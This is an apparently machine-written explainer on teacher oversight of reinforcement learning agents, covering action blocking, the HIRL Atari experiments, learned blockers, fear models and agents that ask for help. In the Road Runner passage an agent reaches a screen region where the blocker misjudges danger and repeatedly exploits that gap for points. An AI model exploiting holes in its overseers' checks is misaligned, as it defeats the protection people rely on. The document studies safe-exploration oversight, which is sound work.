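# Teacher oversight of a reinforcement learning agent's actions

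## What does it mean for a teacher to oversee a learning agent's actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving a score, without being given the right answers. An agent learning chess plays many games and gradually favors the moves that won, and an agent learning to make a robot walk falls many times first. These errors are harmless in a game, but on a road even one is unacceptable if it can kill someone.

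In teacher oversight, a teacher, either a person or another program, watches the actions the agent chooses and stops or changes the dangerous ones before they do damage. A safety driver in a self-driving car does this, as does an instructor sitting next to a student driver.

### How an agent learns

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a gridworld, a board of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time. The goal square gives a reward of +1, a few lava pits give −200, and every other square gives 0. Each square has a two-digit name, and a step to the right from square 33 lands in 43, which is lava.

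The agent's situation at any moment, here the square it stands on, is the state. Its four possible moves are its actions. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the agent reaches on its third move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at the start. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, researchers call this a Markov decision process (MDP). They write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ) of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards and the discount factor.

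Many agents learn by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. With accurate Q-values the job would be easy, since the agent could always pick the highest. It starts with guesses instead, often all zero, and corrects one of them after every step. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard correction, known as Q-learning:

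$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The reward plus the discounted value of the best next action gives a new estimate of a's value in s, and the agent moves its old estimate a fraction η of the way toward the new one. Everything the agent learns from this step comes from the state, action, next state and reward, which together form the learning tuple. A teacher who can edit this tuple therefore has considerable control over what the agent learns.

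An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one, so it also has to explore. The simplest method is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent takes even the lowest-rated action about once in forty visits to a square.

Algorithms differ in how they treat these random moves. Suppose the agent has just stepped down from 34 to 33, where its best move is worth 0.8, and its next move is a random one to the right, which it already rates at −200. Q-learning assumes the best move comes next, so it credits the step down with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the move the agent actually makes next, so it credits the same step with 0.9 × −200 = −180. Sarsa is an on-policy method: it learns the value of the policy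 the agent is following, including its random moves, and it needs actions chosen by that policy. Q-learning is off-policy and can learn from actions chosen by anyone, including an older version of the agent or a person. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, says off-policy learning has the advantage that a poor exploratory move does not lower the estimate. On-policy learning also has an advantage next to lava, because an agent that stumbles once in forty visits really is in danger at square 33. The distinction matters for oversight because a teacher who substitutes an action gives the agent experience that its own policy did not generate.

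### Why a penalty comes too late

The penalty for entering the lava is 200, against a reward of 1, but the agent starts with no information about it. All its estimates are zero, so it chooses among the four moves from square 33 at random and enters the lava a quarter of the time. Over three such visits, it has a 58 percent chance of falling in at least once. Raising the penalty to two million would not change this figure, because the penalty has no influence on the agent until the agent has received it.

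*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) argues that, without prior knowledge, an agent that learns purely from experience will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it "or a similar action". An agent that generalises well might avoid other lava pits after falling into one, but it still has to fall into the first. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes the same argument about states, since random exploration has to visit an undesirable state before anything can label it undesirable. Moving the danger from the reward to a separate constraint doesn't solve the problem. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) treats the question of how to identify catastrophic actions without trying them as a fundamental obstacle for both formulations.

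The usual exploration rules choose actions at random or favour untried ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observes that they do not steer the agent away from dangerous situations. That is tolerable in a simulator, but a real drone, to use an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cannot crash thousands of times.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption. It considers agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an untried course of action might always lead to a larger reward. The paper proves that, with probability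 1, any given event will then either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means that the agent is either destroyed or ends up so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried, which the paper calls incapacitation.

The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, which seems safe enough. The guarantee of optimal behaviour in every computable world is more questionable, since few engineers would ask for it, and the theorem doesn't apply to an agent with a less ambitious goal. Cohen and colleagues themselves propose such an agent, which leaves exploration to a mentor.

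Knowledge of what is dangerous has to come from outside the agent's own experience. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) review the field's exploration methods in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that those using no outside knowledge can reduce the number of disasters but cannot rule them out.

### The oversight loop

A teacher supplies that knowledge one action at a time. Each step of the agent's learning then goes like this:

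1. The agent observes the state and picks an action. This is the proposed action, and nothing has happened in the world yet.
2. The teacher looks at the state and the proposal and decides whether to let it through.
3. If the teacher objects, it intervenes, by holding the action back or by putting another in its place. Whatever finally reaches the environment is the executed action.
4. The environment moves to a new state and produces a reward.
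5. The agent receives a learning tuple, which the teacher may have altered, and updates its estimates.

Which actions the teacher should object to depends on the definition of a catastrophic action. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic only if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. The teacher steps in when a car is about to hit a pedestrian, but lets it crawl along at half the speed limit, because the agent finds out what good driving is by driving badly. If the teacher corrected every clumsy move, the agent would have very little to learn from.

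Abel and colleagues turned the loop into a piece of software they call a protocol program. The environment is an ordinary MDP. The agent is a function L that takes in a state and a reward and returns an action. The human is a function H that takes in some information, such as the history so far and a proposed action, and returns advice. The protocol program P stands between agent and environment and calls on L and H as it needs them. From the outside P has exactly the same inputs and outputs as L, so an engineer can put it wherever the bare agent would have gone. The version that blocks dangerous actions is only a few lines long:

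```
a = L(s, r)
while the teacher rejects action a in state s:
    r = penalty
    a = L(s, r)
send a to the environment
```

In the lava example, the agent is in state 34 and proposes to go down. The teacher allows the move, and the agent receives an ordinary tuple (state 34, action down, next state 33, reward 0). The agent then proposes to go right. The teacher blocks this action, so nothing is sent to the environment. Instead, the protocol program gives the agent a made-up tuple in which it moved right from state 33, ended up back in 33 and received a reward of −200 or lower. The program then asks the agent for another action.

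With every estimate at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, one block makes Q-learning lower the value of moving right from 0 to −20, which already ranks it below the other three moves. A second attempt would lower it to −38. The agent learns almost the same thing from a block as from a real fall, without touching the lava. If lava ends the game, the target after a fall is −200. After a block, the target is −200 plus 0.9 times the value of standing on square 33. If reaching the goal also ends the game, no square is worth more than 1, so the two targets differ by less than 1.

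The agent gets no signal that anyone blocked it. Its experience is the same as if there were a wall on the right side of square 33 and walking into it brought a penalty. There is no such wall, but learning to avoid it usually produces the right behaviour. An ε-greedy agent will still propose the fatal step about once in forty visits, however low its estimated value, so the teacher has to keep blocking it. Abel and colleagues therefore have the program store each blocked pair of state and action. Once the table holds every catastrophic pair, the program can do the blocking alone. This works on a board with a few dozen squares. Camera images never repeat exactly, so the program would have to generalise from the blocks it has seen, which is much harder.

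In those few lines of code, nothing on the board moves while the agent and teacher go back and forth over square 33. But a car on a motorway keeps moving while its controller looks for a better action, so sending no action also has consequences, possibly terrible ones. Saunders and colleagues, who had a person oversee agents playing Atari games, used a variant that handles this. The overseer sends the environment a safe action in place of the catastrophic one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward. The environment must also run slowly enough for a person to step in, a requirement they list that no software removes.

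Abel and colleagues tested their protocol on Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, after adding a speed limit for the paddle and a large penalty for breaking it. Over 16 trials of 400,000 actions each, the unprotected agent gradually learned to respect the limit and nearly caught up with the protected one. Its total score was still around five times worse because of the penalties it received while learning. The odd-looking tuples given to the protected agent didn't seem to harm its learning. The experiment is modest evidence that blocking need not spoil learning, but it doesn't show whether a person could keep up, because the "human" was a short program that read the paddle's speed directly from the game and never got tired or misjudged a case.

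*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes the same situation from the agent's side. It adds to the MDP a function that gives the probability of each action being executed, given the state and the agent's policy. In an ordinary MDP, this function reproduces the policy. With a teacher present, the policy the agent has learned differs from the observable policy, which is the one an observer would infer from watching what happens. If the teacher leaves, the agent acts on its own policy. In square 33, a beginner's own policy gives moving right a probability of one quarter, while the observable policy gives it zero.

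### Other kinds of teaching

People can help a learning agent without checking its actions. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez sort human input into demonstration, feedback and intervention, and only intervention counts as oversight here.

In demonstration, a person performs the task beforehand and the agent starts by imitating them. This makes the agent far safer at first than one that acts at random. Saunders and colleagues explain that imitation is not enough alone, because any gap between the person's behaviour and the agent's copy can produce an unsafe action. Further learning by trial and error, which happens after the demonstrator has left, can also introduce dangerous behaviour that the person never showed. They see imitation as a good way to start an agent off before oversight begins.

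Feedback comes after the agent acts. A person rates what the agent did or compares two attempts, and these judgments serve as the reward. The best-known example is the training of ChatGPT on human preferences. Feedback can be an excellent way to tell an agent what people want when nobody can write the reward as a formula. As protection, however, it has the same defect as the lava penalty because it arrives after the harm is done. The protocol program can change the states the agent observes, the rewards it receives or the actions it sends out, but changing only the reward doesn't block the agent from entering the lava.

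### Four design choices

The loop leaves most of the engineering undecided, including whether the teacher is a person or a program. A person can recognise dangers that nobody thought to write down, but Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez note that human takeover guarantees zero violations only if the person always acts correctly, and that the human time required becomes prohibitive in complex environments. A program costs little to run and doesn't get tired. It might be a classifier trained on a person's past decisions, or a shield, which permits only actions shown to be safe under a model of the environment. Either can fail in situations that its training examples or model left out.

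Teachers can also differ in when they act. In the lava world, the teacher checks every move. A teacher could instead wait for a trigger, such as a warning that the agent is entering unfamiliar territory, or for the agent to ask for help. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes some methods in which the agent starts the exchange and others in which the teacher does.

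A teacher that objects to an action can refuse it and ask the agent for another, or substitute an action it knows to be safe. If actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the teacher can move the proposed value to the nearest safe one, which changes the agent's choice as little as possible. It can also remove dangerous options before the agent chooses, or take over the controls for several seconds and hand them back once the danger has passed.

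The remaining choice is what to record for the agent to learn from, and small differences in the record have large effects. Suppose the agent on square 33 proposes to go right, into the lava, and the teacher moves it up to 34 instead. The learning tuple could pair "right" with a penalty, as in the Atari experiments. It could instead record the executed action, "up", with its true result, which teaches the agent about going up but not about the lava. *BEE* (2026), a method for training robots, records the person's correction as the executed action, stores every step in a common memory, and also stores the corrected stretches in a second memory of demonstrations. If a programmer mistakenly paired the proposed action with the executed result, going right from 33 would appear to lead safely to 34, and the agent would learn that moving into the lava is harmless. Even recording "up" correctly raises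 a difficulty, because the agent's policy did not choose that action. The off-policy learner in *BEE* can use the record as it is, but an on-policy learner would treat the teacher's decision as its own.

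## Can a person block every catastrophic action while an agent learns?

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested a scheme called Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL). A person watched an agent learn an Atari game for four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A program trained on that person's decisions then took over the blocking. In two of the three games, the agent learned to play well without any catastrophes. In the third, it kept dying, but 50 times less often than an agent with no supervisor.

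### From human to blocker

Dying in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, where a paddle moves up and down to return a ball, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the normal game. In Space Invaders, where a cannon fires at descending aliens from behind barriers, the agent must not shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, where a bird runs from a coyote, it must not lose a life on the first level.

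Two of the researchers acted as the overseer. They slowed the game down, looked at every frame, and blocked and penalised each catastrophic action the agent proposed. The software stored each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer had blocked the action.

The researchers then paused the game and trained the blocker on these labels. The blocker is a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns in images. It takes in the screen and the proposed action and produces a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means the person would probably have intervened. The person then left, the game went back to normal speed, and the agent played for another 12 to 24 hours with the blocker checking its actions.

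Someone still has to choose the score at which the blocker stops an action. If a fatal move scores 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 lets it through, while a threshold of 0.1 stops it along with many harmless moves that score 0.15. A false alarm wastes one of the agent's moves, but a miss allows the catastrophe the blocker is meant to prevent, so the researchers accepted many false alarms to avoid misses. Their method is to start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game. However, they could check for misses only in the examples they had collected.

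When the blocker rejected an action, another had to replace it. In Pong, the blocker always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, it made the agent choose again, but it never blocked the action it scored as least dangerous, so the agent always had at least one move left.

### Results in three games

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and blocking did not appear to slow their learning.

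The Pong blocker also worked on agents that weren't used to train it. Saunders and colleagues attached it to agents with different network designs and to one that used a different learning algorithm. They also tested it on an agent trained to earn points for entering the forbidden zone, and the blocker stopped every attempt. This is a demanding test because such an agent constantly proposes the catastrophic action. But the forbidden zone in Pong is simple to define, since it depends only on whether the paddle is near the bottom of the screen.

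Road Runner has more ways to die, and the game rewards some of them. An agent that dies at the right moment on the first level can replay part of it and earn more points than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. The first blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and the agent rarely died early in training. After 16 million frames, however, the agent, while seeking points, reached a part of the screen where the blocker treated dangerous actions as safe. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

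The agent did not need to know about the blocker for this to happen. It tried many actions at random, the blocker stopped most of the fatal ones, and the few that got through earned extra points, so the agent learned to repeat them. If a blocker makes one mistake in a rarely visited part of the game, the agent may therefore return there thousands of times.

The researchers found mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and then retrained the blocker.

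| Road Runner agent | Deaths per frame |
|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 |
| First blocker | 0.002 |
| Blocker after 20 minutes of label corrections | 0.0001 |

Twenty minutes of work cut the death rate by a factor of 20, which suggests that a few wrong labels can cause many deaths. But at 0.0001 deaths per frame, the agent would still die about 1,600 times over 16 million frames. Saunders and colleagues call the overall result a mixed success, which seems fair.

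### Why penalties alone did not work

To check whether the penalty alone would have been enough in Pong, the researchers trained agents that started out under the same human oversight and afterwards received penalties without any blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, so a catastrophe could never benefit the agent. They could not do this in Space Invaders because the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but in all three games they never seemed to stop causing them completely.

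*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already described why this might happen. An agent that keeps its estimates in a table, like the one in the lava world, never forgets a bad square, because the square's entry changes only when the agent goes there again. A neural network uses the same weights for all situations, so each update for a common situation can also shift its estimates for rare ones. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience no longer contains any. Many agents learn from a store of recent experience, and when the last catastrophe drops out of that store, nothing keeps the estimate low. The agent then returns to the danger, has another catastrophe, learns to avoid it and forgets again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent forgets that too.

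In an interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that an agent learning to drive from penalties alone would have to run people over every now and then to remember that doing so is bad.

A simpler explanation for the Pong results is that the agent draws its actions at random from a set of probabilities and sometimes draws a forbidden one. To separate the two explanations, Saunders and colleagues took an agent trained under HIRL and counted how often it proposed to enter the forbidden zone with the blocker still in place. They could switch off the randomness by making the agent always take its top-rated action, and switch off the learning by setting the learning rate to zero.

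| How the agent picks actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from its policy | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the top-rated action | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random from its policy | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the top-rated action | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning increased the attempts, which suggests that bad luck was not the main cause. Stopping the learning cut the attempts to a quarter when the randomness was kept and to zero when it was removed, which points to forgetting. Long after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten, which also fits forgetting.

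The blocker doesn't have this problem because its training ends before it takes over, so no later training can overwrite what it has learned. It has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning, because the agent can propose the same catastrophic action again even after a million frames of perfect behavior.

Lipton and colleagues propose a different solution that adds a second network, called a fear model. After each catastrophe, the program adds the last few states before it to a permanent list of dangerous states. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so dangerous ones never become rare in its data. It learns to estimate the probability F(s) that state s will soon lead to a catastrophe. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, the program subtracts λF(s′) from the target, where s′ is the state the agent has just reached and λ sets the strength of the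 penalty.

This could make an agent too cautious, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the lost reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, an accurate fear model lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε, or 0.01 per step when λ = 1 and ε = 0.01. Agents trained with the fear model learned to avoid catastrophes permanently on two simple problems, and they also improved on several Atari games. But the fear model learns from catastrophes that have already happened, so it cannot prevent the first one.

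### Dangers that need earlier action

All the catastrophes in HIRL were what Saunders and colleagues call locally avoidable, meaning that the agent can escape them by changing course just before they happen. For example, a Pong paddle about to enter the forbidden zone only has to move up. But when the ball is about to pass the paddle, it is often too late to avoid losing the point, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer who had to prevent lost points would need to be good at Pong, whereas the overseers in the experiment only had to see what was about to happen. Driving involves both sorts of danger, and the researchers expect HIRL to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones.

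*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters with a simulated puck that has to reach a target without touching a barrier. The puck's top speed is 0.025 units per step. In one version, it can change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once. In the other, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from top speed, and a blocker that reacts one step before the barrier is too late to prevent a collision. The paper's version of HIRL protected the first puck but could not reliably protect the second, or a robot arm and two four-legged walkers in other tasks.

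Before the agent acts, their own method, MBHI, uses a learned model of the environment to simulate the agent's policy for several steps, and the blocker checks each predicted state. If any state looks too dangerous, a planner takes over and searches the same model for a safer action. With this look-ahead, the puck had almost no catastrophes with either set of brakes, and the other tasks had fewer as well. Someone has to choose how many steps ahead to look, which requires some knowledge of the task. For example, five steps would not be enough for a puck with weak brakes moving at full speed.

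### How much human time it takes

A person can't watch an agent for 100 million steps, so the scheme depends on how quickly the blocker can learn. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C with a short formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here t_human is the time the person needs to judge one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must review for each catastrophic one. In Pong the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples, and one observation in 166 was catastrophic. This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

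The ratio was this low only because the agent was still bad at Pong. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and ρ rose to around 100,000. With an agent this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous work. A person who wants to collect examples of danger must therefore supervise a careful agent for much longer than a clumsy one.

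Dangers that appear late in training take just as much human time to guard against. In all three games, the agent could cause a catastrophe from the start. But in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, the agents of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing this would take a year or more. At the Pong speed of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years. Saunders says in *Q&A with William Saunders* that if new situations turn up late in training, either the person has to watch the whole time or something has to detect the new situation and call the person back.

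Even so, the blocker saved a lot of work in the simpler games. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames took 4 hours, and they estimate that overseeing all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the same labelling rate, it would have taken 500. The lower number makes sense if the person only has to judge every fourth frame, which is how often this agent chose a new action, but the saving is large either way.

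### Attempts to reduce the labour

Saunders and colleagues suggested six ways to reduce the human time required. Blockers could learn from fewer examples, and agents from less experience. The agent could seek out catastrophes early, while the person is still there. The system could call the person only when needed, or ask for the reasons behind a block. The agent could also learn a model of the world and use it to identify dangerous actions without trying them. Researchers have since worked on all six.

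*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combines a blocker with a learned model. The agent first moves at random for 50 episodes, and a network learns from these to predict the next state and reward. For the next 150 episodes, a planner simulates many random sequences of actions, picks the one with the best predicted reward and carries out its first action. An ordinary learning agent then starts from the successful runs and trains for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocks unsafe actions for at most the first 1,000 steps, and then a blocker takes over.

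The experiments used two small gridworlds, one with a fire to avoid and one with water around an island. The outcome measured was the number of catastrophes during training.

| Agent | Fire grid | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary agent with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid agent | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid agent with blocker | 7 | 22 |

The planning alone prevented many catastrophes, because an agent that learns faster spends less time acting incompetently. Prakash and colleagues also say that their blocker learned better because the early random moves gave it more varied examples. They emphasise its recall, the share of dangerous actions it catches, but on average this did not improve. Across the four training sets they tried, from 500 to 2,000 human-labelled steps, mean recall was 98 percent for the hybrid's blocker and 98.5 percent for the ordinary one. The hybrid's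 blocker did raise fewer false alarms. After 500 steps, the ordinary blocker caught 98 percent of dangerous actions, but its reported precision and accuracy imply that it also stopped about four in five safe ones, while the hybrid's blocker stopped fewer than half.

After 1,000 labelled steps, the hybrid's blocker had a recall of 100 percent on test data, but the agent still ended up in the water 22 times, even though the island was small and the agent had only four possible moves. The likely reason is that a learning agent reaches states that were not in the test data, which also caused the first Road Runner blocker to fail.

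The more recent *TraCeS* (2025) describes a method that uses a single label for each run to learn which moments in the run broke a safety limit. With at most 1,000 labelled runs per task, its agents usually stayed within the limits in simulated robot tasks, while a simpler method with the same number of labels was much less reliable. Labelling whole runs takes less work than labelling every frame. But each label arrives after the run is over, so the labels can teach a blocker but can't replace the person who blocks while the blocker is still learning.

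*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a way to reduce the number of runs an evaluator must review. The program keeps track of the states the evaluator has already seen and shows a new run only if it contains enough unfamiliar ones. The queries stop as the agent settles into a routine. The method needed about 1,950 queries on average and did better than methods that chose 2,000 runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. What it learned about danger with a simple point-shaped robot also worked for a four-legged one, with no new feedback. However, the evaluator was a script with access to the true answers, and feedback came between rounds of training, so nothing blocked the agent's actions.

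Calling a person in real time is harder. Saunders and colleagues point out that a program that decides when to ask must be as reliable as the blocker, because it must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) covers robots that request help when a situation seems new or risky, and robots whose operators decide when to step in. It concludes that neither approach has been shown to detect every unsafe state.

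Faster learning has reduced the problem for some robots. According to *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), robots with simple grippers can now reach strong performance within hours of real-world training, which is short enough for a person to watch throughout. A robot hand with 16 independently moving joints still needs much more training. Learned supervisors such as *UniIntervene* (2026) and *UniIntervene++* (2026) now do part of the watching, with a person as backup. However, Saunders and colleagues warned that a fast learner can also increase the human time needed, because it soon stops providing examples of danger.

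Seeking out catastrophes helps here, and the researchers had to do it themselves in Space Invaders. After being blocked a few times from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and never went near the other two. Waiting for it to do so would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen. Xu and colleagues also started some episodes right next to the obstacle, and they hid the game's penalty for collisions so that the agent would not learn to stay away too soon. At about 0.1 seconds per judgment, they needed three to five hours of human labelling per task. This approach is clever in a simulator, but with a real machine it means deliberately creating the situations in which a mistake by the overseer would do the most harm.

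It is safer to look for danger in a simulator, and if none exists, a network can learn one from recordings. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had 20 contractors explore a virtual arena with apples to collect and a cliff edge to avoid. A network learned from their recordings to predict what the camera would show after any sequence of actions. People then rated runs generated by this network, including bad ones, and the agent used the resulting reward model to plan its real actions. It ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining unsafe events were the contractors' own mistakes. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall, the agent was about as safe as before, so it could avoid falls even when they were absent from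 the simulator's training data. This supports what Saunders and colleagues hoped, that an agent with a good world model could avoid a catastrophe without experiencing one, which they compare to chemists knowing to avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them.

People spent 160 hours exploring and 10 hours giving feedback to train one agent, compared with four and a half hours for an Atari game. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that total oversight can grow even as people take over less often, because they spend the time on demonstrations, labels and audits instead.

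Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, use a learned simulator and also ask for reasons. A person drives a car around a track in the simulator for about five minutes, occasionally leaving the road on purpose. The person then compares 500 pairs of short clips and says whether each clip is safe. If the person prefers one clip because the other is unsafe, the preference gets a full label of 1. If both are safe and one just shows better driving, the label is 0.75. The reward model therefore learns to put safety ahead of speed. Giving reasons added about half a second to each answer, and the whole set took about 66 minutes. The resulting car spent significantly less time on the grass but also scored fewer points.

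The agent took no unsafe steps in training, compared with roughly 50,000 for a standard agent that learned on the actual track. This comparison slightly favors the method, because the simulator had already learned from 600 recorded drives on that track. The researchers had included some unsafe driving so that it could simulate leaving the road. The method also depended on mostly correct answers about safety. When Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the answers for pairs with an unsafe clip, the method still worked to some extent with up to about 10 percent of them wrong, but it failed beyond 15 percent.

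World models have also reached large robot systems. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned video simulator to train robots that follow spoken or written instructions, and on one benchmark it raised the rate of safe successes by 8.25 percentage points over the best alternative. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal guarantee. Its algorithm learns a model of the environment that includes estimates of the model's own uncertainty. It explores where the model is uncertain, but assumes the worst wherever safety is in doubt. The paper proves that the agent stays safe throughout learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The proof needs regularity assumptions about the environment and the safety constraints, roughly that small changes in what the agent does have small effects. The paper uses a practical variant for camera images, and the evidence for that variant's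 safety is experimental.

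## Who decides when the teacher steps in?

A teacher who checks every action has to pay attention all the time. Involving the teacher only at certain moments saves effort, but someone or something has to pick those moments. The agent makes dangerous mistakes if the teacher steps in too rarely, while stepping in too often saves little effort.

García and Fernández divide the methods by who starts the exchange. Either the agent asks for advice and the teacher stays silent until then, or the teacher watches and offers advice whenever it seems necessary. Their survey also lists methods that give neither side this role in advance. For example, Rosenstein and Barto's controller carries out a weighted average of two actions:

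$$a = k\,a_E + (1-k)\,a_T$$

Here a_E is the agent's action plus some random exploration, and a_T is the teacher's action. The agent can set k to 1 when it is confident, and a teacher who loses confidence in the agent can set k to 0. Values in between can be dangerous. If a tree is ahead and the agent steers 10 degrees left while the teacher steers 10 degrees right, k = 0.5 sends the car straight into the tree.

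In other systems, a gate decides when to pass control between the agent and the teacher. The gate is either a fixed rule or a trained program. The distinction between a gate and an agent that asks for help is slight, because many gates use the agent's own networks. But engineers can retrain or replace a gate without changing the agent's policy.

### When the agent asks

*On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996) proposed two strategies for an agent to ask its teacher for an action. In both, the agent carries out the teacher's action as if it had chosen the action itself, receives the reward and learns from it as usual.

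Under the uniform strategy, the agent asks for advice at a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly over training. This can speed up learning but gives little protection. An agent that asks at 10 percent of its steps gets no advice on nine out of ten visits to square 33, next to the lava.

Under the uncertainty strategy, the agent asks when its best and worst actions have nearly the same estimated value:

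$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a) < c$$

At the start of training all estimates are equal, so the agent sensibly asks for help everywhere. But García and Fernández point out that in a maze the true Q-values of the actions are also very similar, because a wrong step adds only a short detour. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. One move from the goal, the right step is worth 1 and a wrong step is worth 0.81, a gap of 0.19. Thirty moves away, the gap is only 0.009. With c = 0.05, an agent with exact Q-values would still ask for help on every square 14 or more moves from the goal.

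The same rule can also keep an agent from asking when it should, because a wide gap between estimates doesn't mean they are based on experience. Suppose the agent on square 33 has learned that its best move is worth 0.8 but has never tried moving right, so its estimate for that move is still zero. The gap is 0.8, so the agent doesn't ask, even though it has no information about the lava.

In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) use a different sign of uncertainty. Their robot estimates the variance of the total reward it will collect and asks an expert when this variance is high. That should avoid the pointless questions in the maze, where a trained agent's reward hardly varies. However, the robot also learns the variance from experience, so its estimate is least reliable in places it has rarely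 been.

### Asking in unfamiliar places

The algorithm PI-SRL, from *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, asks for help when the agent is somewhere unfamiliar. The agent has a memory of cases, each made up of a state, an action to take there and an estimate of how good the state is. In a new state s, it looks for the nearest remembered state s_j, using ordinary straight-line distance d, and compares that distance with a threshold θ:

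$$\text{risk}(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s,s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the risk is 0, the agent takes the remembered action with a little random noise, which lets it discover improvements. If the risk is 1, the teacher acts until the agent is back in a known state. The teacher in this work is an automatic controller that flies or drives safely but not very well.

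For example, a drone's state might consist of its height in metres and its climbing speed in metres per second. The nearest case in memory is (2.0, 0.5), and the threshold θ is 0.6. At (2.3, 0.9) the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the drone's own policy stays in control. At (2.6, 1.3) the distance is 1.0, so the teacher takes over. The result depends on the units. If the programmer measured height in centimetres, the distance for the first of these states would be about 30, and the teacher would take over there too.

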